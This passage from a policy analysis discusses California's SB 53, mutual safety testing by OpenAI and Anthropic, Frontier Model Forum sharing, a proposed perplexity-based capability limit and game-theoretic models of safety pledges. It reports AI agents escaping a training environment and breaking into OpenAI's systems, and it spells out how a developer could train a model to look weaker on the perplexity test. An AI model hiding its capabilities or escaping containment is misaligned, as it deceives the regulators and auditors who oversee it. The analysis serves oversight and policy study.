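Despite the split, the Responsible Scaling Policy is partly subject to the law. SB 53 bans developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear. Anthropic could therefore face a penalty if it claimed in the policy to use a safeguard that it had secretly switched off.

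Merging the two documents would not have preserved the promise to pause either. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework at any time if it publishes and explains the change, and Anthropic did both in February. A law could do more by requiring companies to give notice before they weaken a promise. With a 90-day notice period, for instance, a company could not drop a safeguard in the same week that a model made it burdensome.

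The evidence so far therefore gives little support to the idea that SB 53 made companies promise less. The effect of consumer law is less clear, since California sued only in November and the federal inquiries are still open. If voluntary incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic fell during 2027 while developers that regulators had left alone kept publishing as before, fear of liability would be a likely explanation.

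### Protection from less careful rivals

Liability could also make companies willing to promise more, if it applies to their competitors too. A developer that spends months testing a model may lose customers to one that skips the tests. If the law requires both to test, the careful developer no longer has that disadvantage.

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the bill would formally require practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed, with fines for companies that broke their public commitments. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* describes this as putting "legal teeth" behind voluntary frameworks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a law that required little it wasn't already doing. But a common minimum is supposed to require more change from careless companies than from careful ones.

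OpenAI's change of position is further evidence that developers see some value in common rules. It had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the later one in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems, although OpenAI also asked for stronger protection of internal controls.

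OpenAI had good reason to want its rivals to report such incidents too. When it disclosed the break-in, it faced lawsuits and demands from several states, while a developer that had hidden a similar failure faced neither. This difference gives some support to Pusateri's complaint that California had singled OpenAI out, whatever the merits of the case. A duty to report would remove the advantage of staying silent if regulators could discover incidents that companies did not report.

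How much the law protects a careful company from less careful competitors depends on the minimum it sets. SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but a careless developer can comply by writing a weak one. The law therefore protects a company that publishes its methods from competitors that would rather not, but does much less for a company that delays a dangerous model. The EU's rules come closer to protecting the company that delays, because the Commission can restrict the sale of a model that does not meet the Act's requirements, even if its developer refused to sign the Code.

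SB 53 also withholds from careful companies some of the information they need about each other. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' safety depends on strong evidence that those rivals can contain the risk. Much of that evidence would concern models that developers use only internally, and developers send summaries of those models' risks to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The secrecy may make developers more candid with the state, but it prevents Anthropic and its rivals from using the summaries to assess one another's safety.

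## Safety agreements between rival AI companies

California keeps developers' reports on their internal models confidential, so a company that wants to know how careful its rivals are has to ask them. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and six developers share information about threats. OpenAI's leaders now want developers to agree on a limit to how capable their models become, but antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to put such an agreement in writing.

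### Two rivals test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI (2025), both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published their results in August.

Each company found faults in the other's models. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests for false statements. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI also published a result in which both Claude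 models beat o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, though OpenAI had designed that test around weaknesses in its own models.

The exchange seems to have needed few formal terms. The companies had to settle which models to test, which safeguards to relax and what to publish. Anyone can query a released model, so the main favour was relaxing the safeguards, which let a competitor look for weaknesses that ordinary users could not easily find. Publishing at the same time gave each company some protection, because either could have answered an unfair report with a harsh one. But that threat may also have made both companies gentler in their reports.

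OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions, partly because each company knew its own models much better than its rival's. The exchange also covered only released models, which is now a bigger limitation. A company would probably want much stricter terms before letting a competitor examine models it keeps for internal use.

### What the Frontier Model Forum put in writing

The members of the Frontier Model Forum went further in March 2025 by signing an agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced AI. The Forum had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

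- **Flaws in models**, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data.
- **Threats to models**, such as a group that is trying to steal or manipulate one.
- **Dangerous capabilities**, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

It also restricts what members may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, such as testing models and improving safeguards. A company that warns its rivals about a dangerous capability also reveals something about how advanced its models are. The restrictions, which bind every member equally, make that disclosure less damaging to the company.

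The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has used some of this material to write guidance on handling requests that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. It credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements, but it is judging its own programme. It also gives no figures for how much each company contributed, so a member might be reading everything and sharing very little.

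A comment in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full text of the Forum's sharing agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The Forum calls the sharing voluntary, so the agreement seems to define precisely what members may share and how they may use it, but to leave how much they share to goodwill.

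The Forum wants to keep this channel separate from regulation, arguing that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to penalties or triggers a duty to report to the government. An industry association has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI was more open with METR than with California's investigators after the Hugging Face break-in, which fits the argument. The Forum accepts mandatory reporting for incidents that meet a clearly defined threshold and would leave near misses to voluntary sharing. That would help companies stay candid about small problems, provided they could not classify serious incidents as near misses.

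### The proposal to limit capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI argues that every developer must follow the same rules, or the cautious ones will lose ground. After an agent escaped from a training environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says it did "at a real competitive cost".

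As a yardstick, Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it eight days earlier. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To calculate perplexity, researchers take text that the model has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

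loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

For example, if a model gives the three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, it does as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

OpenAI published the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

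Publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress. Pachocki thought shared safety measures were worth this disadvantage, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing Anthropic's scores. No clause required either company to publish, so the exchange is a small example of rivals returning a favour.

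In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) nevertheless had serious doubts about using the measure as a limit. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The measure therefore leaves out reinforcement learning, which later teaches the model to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant. Kaplan argued that it misses much of what makes models capable as a result. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic's post also raised two problems with a limit on pretraining. Developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

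A limit on loss would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 as equals because they had roughly the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica points out.

### What a verifiable limit would need

Perplexity can be measured precisely, but a promise based on it is not yet a formal clause. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki wants developers to stay within the limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a "concrete milestone", but he does not define the milestone, so two companies could agree on a model's score and still disagree about whether the limit should apply. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name,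 calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Companies have nothing specific to comply with yet, but that description is too harsh, because a temporary limit can still delay a dangerous model.

They would also need a common test. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the levels. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an independent body could fairly easily create a shared dataset.

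Cheating is harder to prevent. Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but a company close to this limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so one such token in the test data would make its perplexity infinite.

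Subtler versions could also work. Suppose a company trained a model to give a probability of one in a million to each of a group of rare tokens that together make up 1% of the test data. This would add about 0.14 to its loss, assuming natural logarithms. At 2026's pace of progress, that would hide most of a year's improvement, and the model might be almost as useful as before.

Larsen and colleagues therefore want auditors to read the training methods and data, and perhaps to train the model further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. They admit that some cases would be unclear. A company might have a good reason to change how it divides text into tokens, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, but either change could distort the score. An auditor who saw only the score could not tell whether the company had made the change for a good reason or to manipulate the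 result.

Companies could also save up better training methods they discovered under a limit, then use them to catch up very quickly if the limit ended or one company broke it. In the relational-contract model, unused discoveries increase the gain from breaking a promise, so the limit could become harder to keep the longer it lasted. Larsen and colleagues would like to restrict this research too, but an auditor would probably find it harder to verify that researchers had stopped looking for ideas than to check a model's score.

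Despite these problems, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect auditors to notice blatant cheating and think companies could improve a weak standard over time. They acknowledge that a limit on pretraining could displace better measures, but think the benefit of having any real standard probably outweighs that risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives some reason for caution, because a limit on one route to capability makes the other routes more attractive.

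A clause with several measurements would be harder to evade. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures from inside the company. If its rivals did the same, the evaluators could confirm that each company was complying without revealing its secrets to the others.

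### Why a written agreement carries legal risk

US antitrust law generally allows competitors to reach the same decision independently, but can punish them for agreeing on it. A joint promise to hold back more capable models could look like an agreement to give customers a worse product. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding, rejecting their argument that competition would lead to unsafe work.

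Formal clauses that specify precise limits, inspections and penalties would make an agreement easier to enforce, but they would also make it easier for someone suing the companies to prove that the agreement existed.

Companies can still be sued if they avoid written terms, however. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers would presumably have a stronger case if the companies had signed an agreement to limit development.

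Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Their views are compatible if they meant different kinds of work. OpenAI did not need a waiver to publish its scores, and the 2025 tests went ahead without one. A binding limit on what competitors may build is much more likely to need legal protection.

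Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about safety agreements for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber is a business group, and its respondents may not represent the whole profession. One risk of an exemption is that the leading developers could use a safety agreement to protect themselves from new competitors. OpenAI itself says in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

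Chris Meserole, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, has also called for guidance. In June he told a congressional subcommittee that companies need to know what security information they can share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Forum has managed without such guidance so far by keeping its agreement narrow. Guidance might not prevent private lawsuits like the subscribers', though, because it only explains how regulators interpret the law.

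Companies could reduce the risk by making separate promises. Kaplan says developers could adopt Pachocki's idea individually, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already links some of its promises to what rivals do. But if a company later withdrew, its competitors would have no contract to enforce. A government could solve both problems by setting the limit itself, since the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

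### A model of pledges in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study whether these commitments need penalties. In the model, two developers race to complete a number of steps and win a large prize. In each round, a careful developer pays for safety precautions and completes one step. A careless developer skips the precautions and moves faster, but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. If both finish together, they share the prize.

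In one of their examples, the race has 100 steps, the prize is 10,000 and a careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast. The table shows a developer's average winnings per round if carelessness brings a 60% chance of disaster, excluding the small running costs and revenues.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer is careless** | 60 | 30 |

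Carelessness pays better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. If s is the speed of a careless developer and r is the chance of disaster, carelessness spreads even though caution would be better for the two developers together when

1 − 1/s < r < 1 − 1/(3s)

At a speed of 1.5, this range runs from a risk of about 33% to 78%. Developers choose to be careful without any rules when the risk is above the range. When it is below, both do better if they are both careless, and Han and colleagues treat that behavior as desirable innovation.

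They then let the developers make a mutual safety pledge before the race, which takes effect only if both agree. Developers can follow five strategies:

- **The punisher** pledges, keeps its word if its rival also pledges, and penalises a rival that cheats. If there is no agreement, it is careless.
- **The quiet partner** does the same but never penalises anyone.
- **The cheat** pledges and is careless anyway.
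- **The open risk-taker** refuses to pledge and is careless.
- **The independent** refuses to pledge but is always careful.

A pledge without a penalty would not solve the dilemma in the table, because a cheat could sign it and still earn 60 against a careful partner. The penalty in the model slows the cheat. In one version, it reduces the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher wins. If punishing slows the punisher by 1 instead of 0.3, the punisher stops and some cheats survive.

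Han and colleagues compare this arrangement with blanket regulation, which penalises every careless developer whether or not it made a promise.

| Chance of disaster | Penalty for all careless developers | Penalty only for breaking a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Can suppress risk-taking that benefits both developers, if punishment is cheap and strong | Open risk-takers stay outside the pledge and do best |
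| 33% to 78% | Leaves much carelessness if punishment is costly for the punisher | Punishers do best at lower risks in this range, and independents at higher ones |
| Above 78% | Developers are careful | Developers are careful |

The pledge works in the middle range partly because punishers are careful only with partners who have also pledged, so a company that takes risks openly, without pledging, gains no speed advantage over them. The results are similar when an outside institution imposes the penalty, though a weaker penalty does less to reduce carelessness in the middle range.

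### How far the model applies

The case for leaving careless developers unpunished depends on whom a disaster harms. In the model, a disaster destroys only the careless developer's gains. If the chance of disaster were 20% and a disaster also harmed the public by an amount equal to the prize, two careless developers would together earn 120 a round, compared with 100 for two careful ones. But the careless pair would also cause expected public harm of 30 a round. Caution would then be better for society, yet developers could still take risks without penalty by refusing to pledge. For risks like these, a rule that binds everyone looks safer than a voluntary pledge.

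The model also assumes that developers discover each other's breaches. But a company could hide a breach even when compliance with its promise is measured, as the ways of gaming perplexity show. Without inspections, a company that cheated might finish the race before anyone penalised it.

The number of developers matters too. Han and colleagues model pledges between pairs and leave pledges among many developers to future research. They note that in their earlier work on larger races, the range in which developers are careful without rules disappears as more join. Cimpeanu and colleagues later extended the basic race in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (2022) and found less need for regulation when a few developers had far more connections and influence than the rest. Persuading those few could influence the others, which is somewhat encouraging for an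 industry with a handful of leaders.

In the simplest version of the model, signing a pledge costs nothing, but the model can include a cost, which could be the threat of an antitrust lawsuit. A high enough cost might deter careful companies from signing at all. Letting rivals punish each other could increase the legal risk, because a company would benefit from slowing down a competitor. This risk is a reason to prefer the version of the model in which an outside institution imposes the penalty, and Nosenzo and colleagues' findings on self-interested penalties are another.
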